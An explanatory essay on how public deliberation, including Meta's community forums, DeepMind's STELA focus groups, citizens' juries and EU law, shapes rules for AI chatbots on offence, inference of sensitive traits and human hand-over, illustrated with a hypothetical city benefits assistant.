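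Meta's account is selective as well. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. Support for this was between 74% and 84%, but it was higher in every country when users could also see and delete their history. Meta doesn't mention the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, which at least 73% supported in each country. The company was free to reject that proposal, but publishing only the advice it followed hides what it rejected. Meta has since promised to disclose more about how it acts on its forums' results, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

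### Rules that communities set for themselves

A national sample is poorly suited to judging speech that demeans a small group. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians. The participants judged conversations rather than general proposals. Experts on hate speech suggested themes, a language model generated dialogues in which a chatbot behaved badly, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated each dialogue alone, discussed it in a 90-minute session and rated it again. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against those comments.

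In one dialogue, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged after five years as a software engineer. One participant worried that this answer could put someone off higher education. Another wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not tell and to refer the user to somebody who could, a rule that a benefits assistant could adopt almost unchanged.

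Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules into categories, counting some rules more than once. Impartiality made up 21% of the communities' total and at most 4% of any developer's. Preventing harm made up 11% of the communities' total but 31% to 73% of the developers'. The communities also put more weight on helpful answers, good sources and a less certain tone on contested subjects.

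Since the comparison was with developers, it doesn't show that these communities differ from the general public. The results of Meta's forum allow a rough comparison. Participants in both the forum and the focus groups wanted facts from sources they could trust, but they seem to differ on offence. Most people at the forum wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, while several in the focus groups insisted that chatbots should never sacrifice truth for politeness. The focus groups often objected to something subtler than an insult. One Latino participant said that chatbots dwell on the negative side of other cultures, though it would be very strange for one to introduce the United States by mentioning its gun violence. Most of a national sample could find such a description of another culture inoffensive. However, some of the contrast may come from the questions, because the methods differed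 so much.

The differences among the four communities are too small to draw conclusions from. Impartiality accounted for 24% of the Latino groups' rules and 14% of the women's, but those percentages represent only five and three rules.

Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, worked with a professional community, the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia, on an AI interface to its articles. Editors may recognise a bad text at once but struggle to name the principle it breaks, so the researchers had them assess AI-written text, first alone and then together. The result was an "editorial standard", a document of conditions that the AI's output should meet, which the editors can keep revising. Their concern was narrower than that of the members of the public in Meta's forum, who said which kinds of source they would trust. The editors had to decide how text should read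 when their institution is responsible for it. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) takes a related approach to health chatbots, with community members and experts jointly setting the criteria for judging answers.

Peter and Devlin (2025) object in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that STELA was still only consultative, because participants contributed norms but had no power over the finished model. The editors were in a stronger position because their own institution owned the interface.

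### When groups disagree

A developer could apply one default to everyone, which would be the easiest arrangement to publish, test and challenge, and would give everyone the same protection. Meta's forum lends this some support, because on 28 of 36 questions either every country had a majority in favour after deliberation or none did. But a single default will favour some people's preferences over others'. Peter and Devlin cite an admission by OpenAI's researchers that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. More deliberation will not necessarily resolve these differences. Relative to their control groups, Brazilians in the forum became less willing to let international perspectives override local ones, while Spaniards became more willing.

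User choice can settle some of these disputes. After deliberation, 65% of Brazilians but 32% of Germans would let a chatbot use someone's online activity to personalise its answers. When the proposal required the user's permission, it had majority support in all four countries, from 58% in Germany to 83% in Brazil. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) calls this approach "steerable pluralism", in which users or designers choose the values a model follows. It criticises the usual versions for treating disagreement as a matter of adjusting controls, when people with conflicting values often need to work something out together.

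That criticism is strongest where a choice affects people outside the conversation. A user who switches on offensive jokes is usually not the target of them. Forum participants seem to have shared this concern, since majorities in every country opposed letting people use AI in their relationships without the other person's knowledge. User choice therefore needs fixed limits, much as OpenAI's Model Spec combines adjustable defaults with hard rules.

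Several defaults make most sense when they suit the chatbot's purpose. About 75% of participants in each country wanted chatbots that give information to be predictable, while roughly half wanted those meant for amusement to be edgy. Peter and Devlin contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. Under one of STELA's rules, a chatbot must not pretend to know the user personally. That is sensible for the adviser but could spoil the game. *Positive Alignment* also favours standards that suit a system's role. The best arrangement for most products is probably a default for each purpose, with user control over style and memory and firm limits where other people would be harmed.

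Separate defaults for each community are harder to justify. They are technically feasible. *Positive Alignment* describes a design that connects small language models, each representing a community, to a general one, and developers can add a community without retraining the general model. Separate defaults would let a minority get the rules it wants without winning a national vote. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum also preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. But members of a community disagree with one another, and somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Unless a claimant tells the benefits assistant which community's rules she wants, it can only choose them by guessing her ethnicity or religion from what she writes.

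## What have people decided an AI system must not infer?

An AI system can guess a good deal about people who have told it very little. Suppose a claimant asks the city's benefits assistant whether food aid covers sugar-free products, and adds that she can't skip meals. The model may conclude that she has diabetes, and it may be wrong, because she might be shopping for her father. A rule against this could forbid any of four acts:

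- drawing the conclusion. The model treats diabetes as likely while it composes its answer.
- storing it. The assistant adds "diabetic" to her profile, where later conversations will pick it up.
- using it to treat her differently. The assistant tells her about a disability benefit, or flags her form for a fraud check because she left the health section blank.
- saying it aloud. The assistant writes "since you have diabetes", perhaps while her landlord is looking at the screen.

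Each act can happen without the ones after it. If the city forbids only the last act, the assistant can still flag her form, and she will never learn why. If it forbids only different treatment, the word "diabetic" stays in her profile, where another agency or a thief could find it. A ban on drawing the conclusion would protect her best, but it would also keep the assistant from telling her about the disability benefit, which she might have been glad to hear about.

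### Meta's 2024 forum on memory and personalisation

Companies have mostly asked the public about storage. At its October 2024 forum, Meta asked 887 participants how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The organisers recruited a separate sample in each of the five countries, so Chang and colleagues treat the forum as five independent deliberations. The control group had 1,033 people.

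Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic and rated 19 proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They preferred letting users make active choices about an agent's memory to having the agent remember their behaviour and preferences by default or ask permission only once. They also wanted reminders that the agent can personalise its answers. At the earlier 2023 forum, outright opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling users rose by 11 to 16 points and ended above 50% everywhere except Spain.

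The published summaries of the 2024 result differ on whether participants' support for memory was conditional. Stanford CDDRL announced that participants supported it "especially if" transparency and user controls were in place. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported it "as long as" these were in place. The second wording makes transparency and user controls a condition rather than a preference, so an engineer would build different products from the two summaries.

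It is also unclear whom the participants represented. Stanford CDDRL calls them representative samples of the general population, while Meta writes that the forum gathered feedback from "Meta's users". Large majorities had used AI before the forum, including nearly 70% in Turkey. A chatbot can also make inferences about people who have never used one, but probably few of them took part.

The forum said less about conclusions an AI system draws that users never stated. Tech Policy Press points out that an agent can keep both what people submit and what it infers from that material. People who agree to have their submissions kept haven't necessarily agreed to have the inferences kept too. A claimant may be happy for the assistant to remember her question about sugar-free food, but not the diagnosis it inferred from that question.

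Emotion was the main exception. Participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, as long as users knew when an agent was picking up those cues. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that its participants preferred to tell an agent their culture rather than have it infer this from their location or language.

Meta's later policy is a useful test of the four acts. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) explains that the company began to give its assistant a memory at the end of 2024. Meta then announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising, with notice but no opt-out, according to Republic World's *Meta Will Now Use Your Chats With Meta AI to Personalise Ads* (2025). Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* lists the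 UK, the EU and South Korea as exceptions, so the change reached all five countries in the 2024 forum. Participants had not been discussing advertising, but a change with no opt-out is hard to reconcile with their preference for active choices.

Meta excluded conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation and politics from ad targeting. This restricts only one use, so the assistant can still infer these details about a person and store them. The exclusion may not even cover the claimant, because a question about sugar-free food is not obviously a conversation about health.

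User control is also limited when a system observes people other than its user. In November 2025, Meta consulted 550 people in India and the United States about wearable devices such as AI glasses. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that participants strongly supported giving users controls over both passive processing of their surroundings and active capture. But only the wearer has those controls, so they don't protect a stranger whose face or voice the glasses pick up.

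### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

Between February and October 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, convened 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas. They spent 60 hours deciding which uses of biometric technologies are acceptable. These technologies measure bodily traits such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.

A market research agency recruited members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council to include a mix of backgrounds and attitudes to data, so they were not chosen by sortition. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), members questioned police technologists, developers, regulators and civil rights campaigners. The organisers also held separate workshops, each with seven to twelve participants, for people from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. These groups suggested topics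 before the main sessions and commented on the findings afterwards, and at least one person from each also sat on the Council. This arrangement avoids some of the isolation a lone minority member can face, although each workshop meeting lasted only about two hours.

The members wrote 31 recommendations in small groups and did not vote on them as a body. Several call for a new law and an independent regulator that can impose real penalties, and one would ban large-scale use until the law exists. Others would allow use only when people opt in, at least for commercial purposes. The members did not agree on policing. One recommendation would allow cameras to scan crowds outside a railway station but would not allow body-worn cameras, because they disproportionately affect Black people and other ethnic minorities.

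Most of these decisions concern identifying people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022) separates three uses: verification (is this person who she says she is?), identification (who is this?) and categorisation (what kind of person is this?). The explanation given to Council members covered the first two. A camera at the benefits office that matches a claimant's face to her file identifies her, whereas software that detects illness from her voice categorises her.

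One recommendation comes close to a rule on inference. It would stop private companies, such as a supermarket and a gym, from sharing biometric data with one another, "to prevent them forming a bigger picture on you". The members understood that harmless facts become revealing when combined. One member also worried about ending up on a police watchlist for having attended a climate protest, which would mean judging someone's character from where they had been.

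Their accuracy targets would protect people less than they appear to. One recommendation would require 99% accuracy for police uses and at least 95% for others. Software that detects diabetes from speech could meet the lower target by being right about 95% of people with the illness and 95% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 claimants have diabetes, it would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so nearly a third of the people it flags would not have diabetes. Better accuracy also doesn't remove every objection. The institute warns that organisations can still use a technically sound system to make "unfounded judgements" from stereotypes in hiring or education.

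Council members pointed out that people have no real choice about consent if refusing means losing access to the service or waiting in a queue while staff ask whether they are sure. A claimant who needs the money for food, for example, cannot freely refuse under those conditions.

In November 2022 thirty of the members returned to advise the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on its draft approach to biometrics. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), they thought the regulator had taken their earlier concerns seriously, but many still wanted legislation. The ICO dealt with recognition first and left classification, including emotion recognition, to a second stage. The institute doubts that systems said to read gender or emotion have any empirical validity. In May 2025 the UK still had a patchwork of laws, under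 which emotion recognition might already be unlawful, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

### Conclusions about a whole group

Consent and user controls are based on the assumption that an inference concerns one person, who can agree to it or refuse. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, challenged that assumption. In the early 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, hoping to learn why diabetes was so common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon.

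The tribe barred the university's staff from its land and sued. In the 2010 settlement, the university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples. The settlement set no legal precedent. Part of the dispute was about whether individuals had consented, but the tribe also claimed a say over what outsiders could conclude about the Havasupai as a people. Removing the donors' names would not have met that objection, because the conclusions described everyone in the tribe, including those who gave no blood.

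The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include "authority to control", meaning that indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. New Zealand has put a weaker version of this into law. Its Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in force since November 2025, requires organisations to consider the cultural effects on Māori before they use biometrics, but does not give Māori a veto. The code also restricts the use of biometrics to infer emotions or protected traits such as ethnicity.

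The benefits assistant raises the same issue, because its guess about one claimant relies on a pattern in other people's data, and she cannot prevent it by withholding her own. The Havasupai had a tribal council that could object on their behalf, but people with diabetes have only charities and patient groups, which cannot make binding decisions for them. Many of them would also want the assistant to recognise their needs. Group authority seems best suited to communities that already govern themselves. Even in those communities, a veto could block research that some members want, such as the diabetes research the Havasupai wanted.

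### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal limits on inference. One ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. Another covers systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data in order to infer any of these:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
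- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation.

The second ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and technically necessary for it.

Both bans depend on biometric data. The emotion ban doesn't mention biometrics itself, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 read it that way because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data. Software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of an email is therefore outside the ban, while software that infers it from her voice is inside. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. For the benefits assistant, this produces some odd results:

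| Inference | From typed words | From the sound of a voice |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's religion | Outside the ban | Banned |
| The claimant's diabetes | Outside the ban | Outside the ban, because health is not on the list |
| The claimant's distress | Outside the ban | Outside the ban, because she is neither at work nor at school |
| The caseworker's distress | Outside the ban | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |

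The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since August of that year. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Most emotion recognition and sensitive biometric categorisation outside the bans is classed as "high-risk", which means it is lawful under conditions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but its proposal would not change these two bans.

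An inference that the bans don't cover can still be illegal. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, prohibits processing data about health, religion and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner, which could reveal his sexual orientation. A profile entry that reads "diabetic" would need a legal ground even though the claimant never mentioned the illness.

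The law and the public set different limits. Meta's participants would accept emotional inference if users knew about it, but an employer in the EU cannot make it lawful by telling staff or getting their agreement. Employees can rarely refuse freely, which is much the same as the Council's point about queues. Council members cared most about a system's purpose and who benefits from it. The EU's bans depend instead on the trait, the kind of data and the setting. Courts can establish these more easily, but the resulting bans leave gaps that few members of the public would have chosen.

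### Why deleting the trait doesn't work

The four acts are harder to police the earlier they occur. Anyone can see what the assistant says, and an auditor can search what it stores. Detecting different treatment requires comparing many cases. A conclusion the model draws while composing an answer may leave no record.

Engineers often respond by removing the sensitive trait from the data. Suppose that 10% of claimants have diabetes, and that 60% of them ask about sugar-free food, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 claimants, 60 of the 100 with diabetes ask the question, and so do 45 of the 900 without it. The chance that a claimant who asks has diabetes is then:

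(0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

One ordinary question raised the probability from 10% to 57%, and it would be just as informative if the city deleted every diagnosis from its records. If people with diabetes are more likely to claim a certain benefit, a model trained to predict those claims will learn to give weight to the question, even if no one has labelled any claimant as diabetic.

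Deleting the cue isn't practical either, because the assistant has to read the question to answer it. There are also other cues. A second, equally informative cue would raise the probability to 94% if it were independent of the first both among people with diabetes and among people without it. This is the "bigger picture" that worried the Biometrics Council, and it is a good reason to limit how much data an organisation can combine. Not asking is informative too, since a claimant who never asks about sugar-free food has only a 4.5% chance of having diabetes.

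### What can be tested

A tester can look for evidence of each act, though with different degrees of confidence.

| Act | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the conclusion | Train a simple program to predict the trait from the model's internal activity | Whether the model makes any use of the information |
| Storing it | Search profiles, summaries and logs for the trait, then try to predict it from whatever else they contain | Copies held in other systems |
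| Using it | Send pairs of messages that differ only in the cue, and compare how the system treats them | Cues that nobody thought to vary |
| Saying it | Ask the assistant in many ways what it has guessed about the user | Questions that nobody thought to ask |

The paired test is the most useful for a benefits agency. Testers invent the claimants, so they don't need anyone's medical records. The claimants are identical except that half ask about sugar-free food. Both groups should face fraud checks at the same rate, even though the answers they get should differ. The agency would need roughly 450 conversations from each group to tell a rate of 10% from one of 5%.

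Invented claimants may not write like real ones, so the agency should also compare outcomes for real people with and without diabetes whose circumstances are otherwise similar. That requires knowing who has diabetes, but the rule is meant to keep the agency from finding out. Volunteers could tell an independent tester whether they have it, and the tester would report only the totals. The AI Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

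Stored data needs a separate check after a user deletes something. If the assistant has summarised a conversation, deleting the original may leave behind a summary that still describes the user as "diabetic".

A rule that "the assistant must not infer illness" is hard to test. A panel would do better to prohibit the assistant from recording a condition the claimant has not stated and from letting a suspected condition affect a fraud check, because a tester can catch an agency breaking either rule.

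## When do people want an AI system to hand over to a human or stop?

An assistant that only answers questions leaves the next step to the claimant. If it can also submit a form or change a payment, the city has to decide when the assistant must wait for a person. "Keep a human in the loop" is too vague to settle this, because it could mean several arrangements in which staff would have different duties.

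| Act | What happens with the benefits assistant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for approval | It fills in a form and waits for the claimant or a caseworker to submit it | Someone who understands the form and can say no |
| Passing a case to staff | It sends the conversation to a caseworker, who takes over | A caseworker with time, and a record of what the claimant has already said |
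| Refusing | It declines to advise her on whether to move in with her partner | Somewhere else to ask |
| Halting a task | It stops partway through a batch of letters because two records conflict | A way to correct the letters it has already sent |
| Withdrawing the system | The city switches it off after a run of wrong answers | A manager with the power to do so, and enough staff to take the calls |

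Asking for approval and passing on a case are ways of handing over, and the other three are ways of stopping. A claimant who is refused an answer may miss a deadline, though refusal appeals to a city because it costs little and avoids wrong answers. Withdrawal can't depend on the assistant detecting its own errors. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes letting both human operators and authorised software suspend an agent, under rules agreed beforehand.

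### What should make the system wait

People most often mention high stakes as a reason to involve a human. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted a human always in the loop in critical domains such as healthcare. The same participant thought automated systems might work independently on less important tasks if people could intervene after an error. Another worried about a system deciding alone, but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

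Uncertainty is another common trigger, as with the STELA participant who wanted a chatbot to admit when it can't tell. Cheng and colleagues describe one way to build this, called KnowNo, in which a robot that plans with a language model asks for help when its confidence falls below a set level. KnowNo uses past cases to set that level, so it is less reliable when new cases look different. It also can't catch every error, since a model may be confident and wrong.

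People want a check before an AI system does something that is hard to reverse. The Brussels jury on electricity cuts, for example, would not let a system disconnect anyone until somebody had checked the situation. A benefits agency can repay money it withheld by mistake, but the claimant may have lost her flat by then.

A request for a human is the easiest trigger to build because the system doesn't have to estimate anything. One participant in *Cautious optimism* wanted to be able to opt out of a medical AI system at any time. People can only ask for a human or opt out if they know they are dealing with a machine.

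Distress is the most awkward trigger for a handover, because detecting it from the way a claimant writes means inferring her emotional state, which she may not want the assistant to do. It would be better for the assistant to respond to what she says outright, such as that she has an eviction notice or no food in the house. It could then offer her a caseworker and let her decide, since some people would rather type about their debts than talk about them.

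### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 asked the public directly about AI agents. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. They deliberated on an AI-assisted online platform. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also served as experts.

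Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the agent to get approval before finalising an action. They also consistently prioritised being told when they are dealing with an agent.

Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages or a control-group comparison for any of these findings. "Open to" could describe 55% of participants or 85%, and a company could cite the result to support almost any agent with a confirmation button.

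Meta's two guiding questions, "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", also favoured the use of agents. Neither prompted participants to say that an agent should not do a task at all, so their caution about medicine and finance is probably more informative than their openness.

They seem to have been asking for the user's own approval. That works for a payment, because the user knows whom she meant to pay and how much, but it works less well for a medical task, where she may have turned to the agent because she couldn't judge the dose herself. If the benefits assistant fills in a form wrongly, a claimant who doesn't know the rules won't catch the mistake when she approves it, and the city may later hold her responsible.

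Siu has announced a 2026 round with more companies and a wider scope. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a July 2026 symposium, still listed only the 2025 forum.

### A survey of a thousand people

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, put similar questions to more than a thousand people. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important.

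These figures are useful, but they do not come from the kind of deliberation the forum used. The Collective Intelligence Project runs the surveys as "Global Dialogues", and its *Democracy and AI* describes them as a way to reach considered judgements after people have seen trade-offs and disagreement. However, the agents survey reports a single set of answers, so unlike a deliberative poll it can't show whether people keep their opinions after hearing the arguments against them. The organisation also says that a later round of the Dialogues was not a nationally representative poll.

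The survey and forum findings agree, but they aren't independent. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the organisation developed the survey in close partnership with the forum. The survey's findings then informed the forum, and the organisation helped vet the forum's briefing.

People's preference for an agent that asks first may also weaken with use. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that the "level of oversight does trade off with effort". A person who says in a survey that she would accept a slower agent is imagining a few important questions. If the agent asks her forty times a day, she may start approving without reading. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

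The survey's respondents trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots next, while civil servants were among the least trusted. An assistant that passes a claimant to a caseworker may therefore be sending her to someone she trusts less. It should still do so when her payment is at stake, because only the caseworker can correct her record.

### Human review after a decision

Approval comes before an action, but many people encounter human review only when they appeal a decision. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law. The law concerned algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than chatbots. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the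 workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the duties of the companies that build and use these systems.

The laboratory's summary doesn't report how participants judged the right to appeal. The poll included only 52 Coloradans, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so it could detect only large differences between the state and the country.

Colorado's AI law was to give people who received an adverse decision a statement of reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal for human review "if feasible", according to a Future of Privacy Forum brief. Companies and educational institutions objected that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff. In March 2026, a working group proposed a replacement that would allow human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus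 on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Government Technology adds that organisations would have 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it and to tell people how to request human review "if available". The proposal covered public benefits as well as jobs, housing and healthcare.

Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a stay halted enforcement of the 2024 law because a replacement was likely. It also reports that the working group's proposal became the basis for SB 26-189.

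The objection about staff is fair, but the wording gives organisations a reason not to employ reviewers, because an agency without any could truthfully say that review is not available. Appeals also don't help people who don't realise that a decision was wrong. If the assistant misleads 100 claimants and ten of them appeal, even perfect reviewers will correct only those ten cases. A right of appeal is worth having alongside a rule that requires handover to a human before the decision, but it is a poor replacement for that rule.

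### What juries on clinical AI decided

Healthcare is the clearest test of whether people want a human involved when the machine may be better at the task. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that each spent five days on the question in February 2019. The 36 jurors compared three imaginary systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, the second was as accurate as the experts and partly explained its decisions, and the third was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing.

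| Share choosing each system | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, full explanation | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Expert accuracy, partial explanation | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Most accurate, no explanation | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

When a wrong answer could kill someone, jurors cared more about having the most accurate system than about getting explanations. One group said of the transplant system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", though a patient who did not get the kidney might disagree. Outside healthcare, jurors gave more weight to people's chance to learn from a decision and to humans' ability to find and correct bias.

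The researchers chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, so the votes don't show that real systems deserve this trust. The jurors were also choosing between accuracy and explanation, not deciding whether a system should treat patients without a doctor.

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian jury that considered the wider question of when, if ever, AI should detect or diagnose disease. Organisers invited 6,000 households and selected 30 people from the 109 eligible volunteers. The jurors spent 15 days online and three days together in Sydney, and a recommendation needed at least 24 votes. They made 15 recommendations, all but two of them unanimously.

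The jury asserted a right of access to clinical AI and did not want to ban it. But it worried about dehumanised care and about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It wanted training bodies to make sure that clinicians understand the systems they use, including their shortcomings. This makes clinicians responsible for resisting automation bias, and training may not be enough to prepare them for that.

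*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the jury, although three of the four evaluators had helped to run it. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, but nearly a third thought they had too little time. The evaluators suggest asking a narrower question next time. A question such as "When must a radiologist look at the scan before the patient gets a result?" would probably have produced something closer to a rule for how an AI system should behave.

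Other exercises also favoured human involvement. An Irish citizens' jury of 24 people, which met from September to December 2024, emphasised keeping people central to healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Patient Safety Learning reports that, in evidence gathered for Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, patients and the public expected a human clinician to check and validate clinical decisions that involve AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, lists human oversight among the public's main expectations.

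It is hard to give people both things they asked for. Suppose a clinician is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, a system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about two-thirds of the time, so a clinician who overrules it based only on her own reading of the same scan will do harm more often than good. Her check is most useful when she has information the system lacks, such as the patient's history or what the patient wants.

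### Turning stakes and uncertainty into a threshold

An engineer can't build "hand over when the stakes are high" without a number. One simple rule is to hand over when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of a review:

chance of error × harm > cost of review

Suppose a wrong answer about housing support would do a claimant €2,000 of harm, and a caseworker's review costs €15. The assistant should then hand over to the caseworker when its chance of being wrong is above 15 / 2,000, or 0.75%. If it is wrong about the income limit 0.3% of the time, the expected harm is €6 and it can answer. It should hand over questions about what happens when a partner moves out if it gets those wrong 3% of the time, because the expected harm is then €60.

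Estimating the chance of error is a job for engineers, and they can get it wrong. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in testing, they would need to check about 400 answers of the same kind to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.75%. Estimating the cost of a review is mostly a job for the agency's accountants.

The size of the harm is a value judgement. An accountant can add up the lost rent but can't decide how much weight to give a month of fear or a child's change of school. Few people could put a price on these, so a panel might find it easier to say how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one such error. A harm of €2,000 implies 133 reviews. If the panel said 500, the implied harm would be €7,500 and the threshold would fall to 0.2%. The assistant would then have to hand over questions about the income limit too, even though the engineers' estimates had not changed.

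The formula leaves out several things that the public may care about:

- The claimant's wait. The €15 pays for the caseworker's time, but if a delay costs the claimant another €25, the threshold rises to 2%.
- Who suffers the errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong 0.2% of the time for most claimants but 3.2% of the time for the tenth who write in a second language. The average is 0.5%, so a rule based on the average would never hand over, although the risk to that tenth is more than four times the threshold.
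- Whether anyone can repair the harm. A €2,000 loss that the city refunds in a week counts the same as one that leads to an eviction.
- Entitlement. A claimant who asks for a person may deserve one even if the assistant is almost certainly right.
- Repetition. One outdated page of guidance could mislead thousands of people in the same way, and each conversation might look safe on its own.

The formula is still useful despite these omissions, but it should be only one of the triggers. A panel could first set fixed rules, such as always handing over on request and never cutting a payment without a caseworker's decision, and use the threshold for everything else. Withdrawing the system needs a separate limit on errors across all conversations.

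### When the reviewer approves everything

All of this assumes that a human reviewer catches mistakes, which many people who work with these systems doubt. Healthcare professionals who gave evidence to the British commission warned of over-reliance on AI at the expense of professional judgement. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, similarly warned that AI can undermine human judgement and leave a person responsible in name only.

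The threshold makes the problem worse. A caseworker who reviews answers with a 0.75% chance of error will see about 132 correct ones for every wrong one. After a few days, it is natural to approve the next one without much thought.

If caseworkers catch only half of the errors in the cases they review, each review prevents half as much harm, so the formula's threshold doubles to 1.5%. Fewer cases then qualify for review, even though most of the public would presumably want better reviews instead.

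There may also be too few reviewers. Suppose the assistant has 2,000 conversations a day and hands over 8% of them, or 160. At 15 minutes each, a caseworker with six hours for reviews can handle 24, so the city needs seven caseworkers. If it has four, 64 claimants are left waiting after the first day and 320 after a working week. Managers will be tempted to raise the threshold or tell staff to hurry.

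A hand-over rule therefore has to describe the review as well as the trigger. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that staff who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off. Reviewers also need a limit on their caseload and the evidence behind each proposal. For the most serious decisions, a caseworker could record her own judgement before she sees the assistant's, which takes longer but prevents her from simply agreeing with it.

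The agency should test the reviewers as well as the assistant, because a low rate of overruled proposals could mean either that the assistant is accurate or that nobody is checking. The agency could add invented cases with known errors to the queue and publish the share that staff catch. Cheng and colleagues would reduce the number of reviews only after measured improvement and with a named human authority's approval, and would keep spot checks afterwards.

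The rule must also cover what happens when no reviewer is available. For the benefits assistant, it might read: "The assistant must not reduce or end a payment until a caseworker has examined the evidence and recorded a decision with reasons. Until then, the payment continues." Under this default, a shortage of reviewers costs the city money instead of leaving the claimant unable to pay her rent, so the city has a reason to hire more reviewers.

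## How does a public judgement become a rule the system follows?

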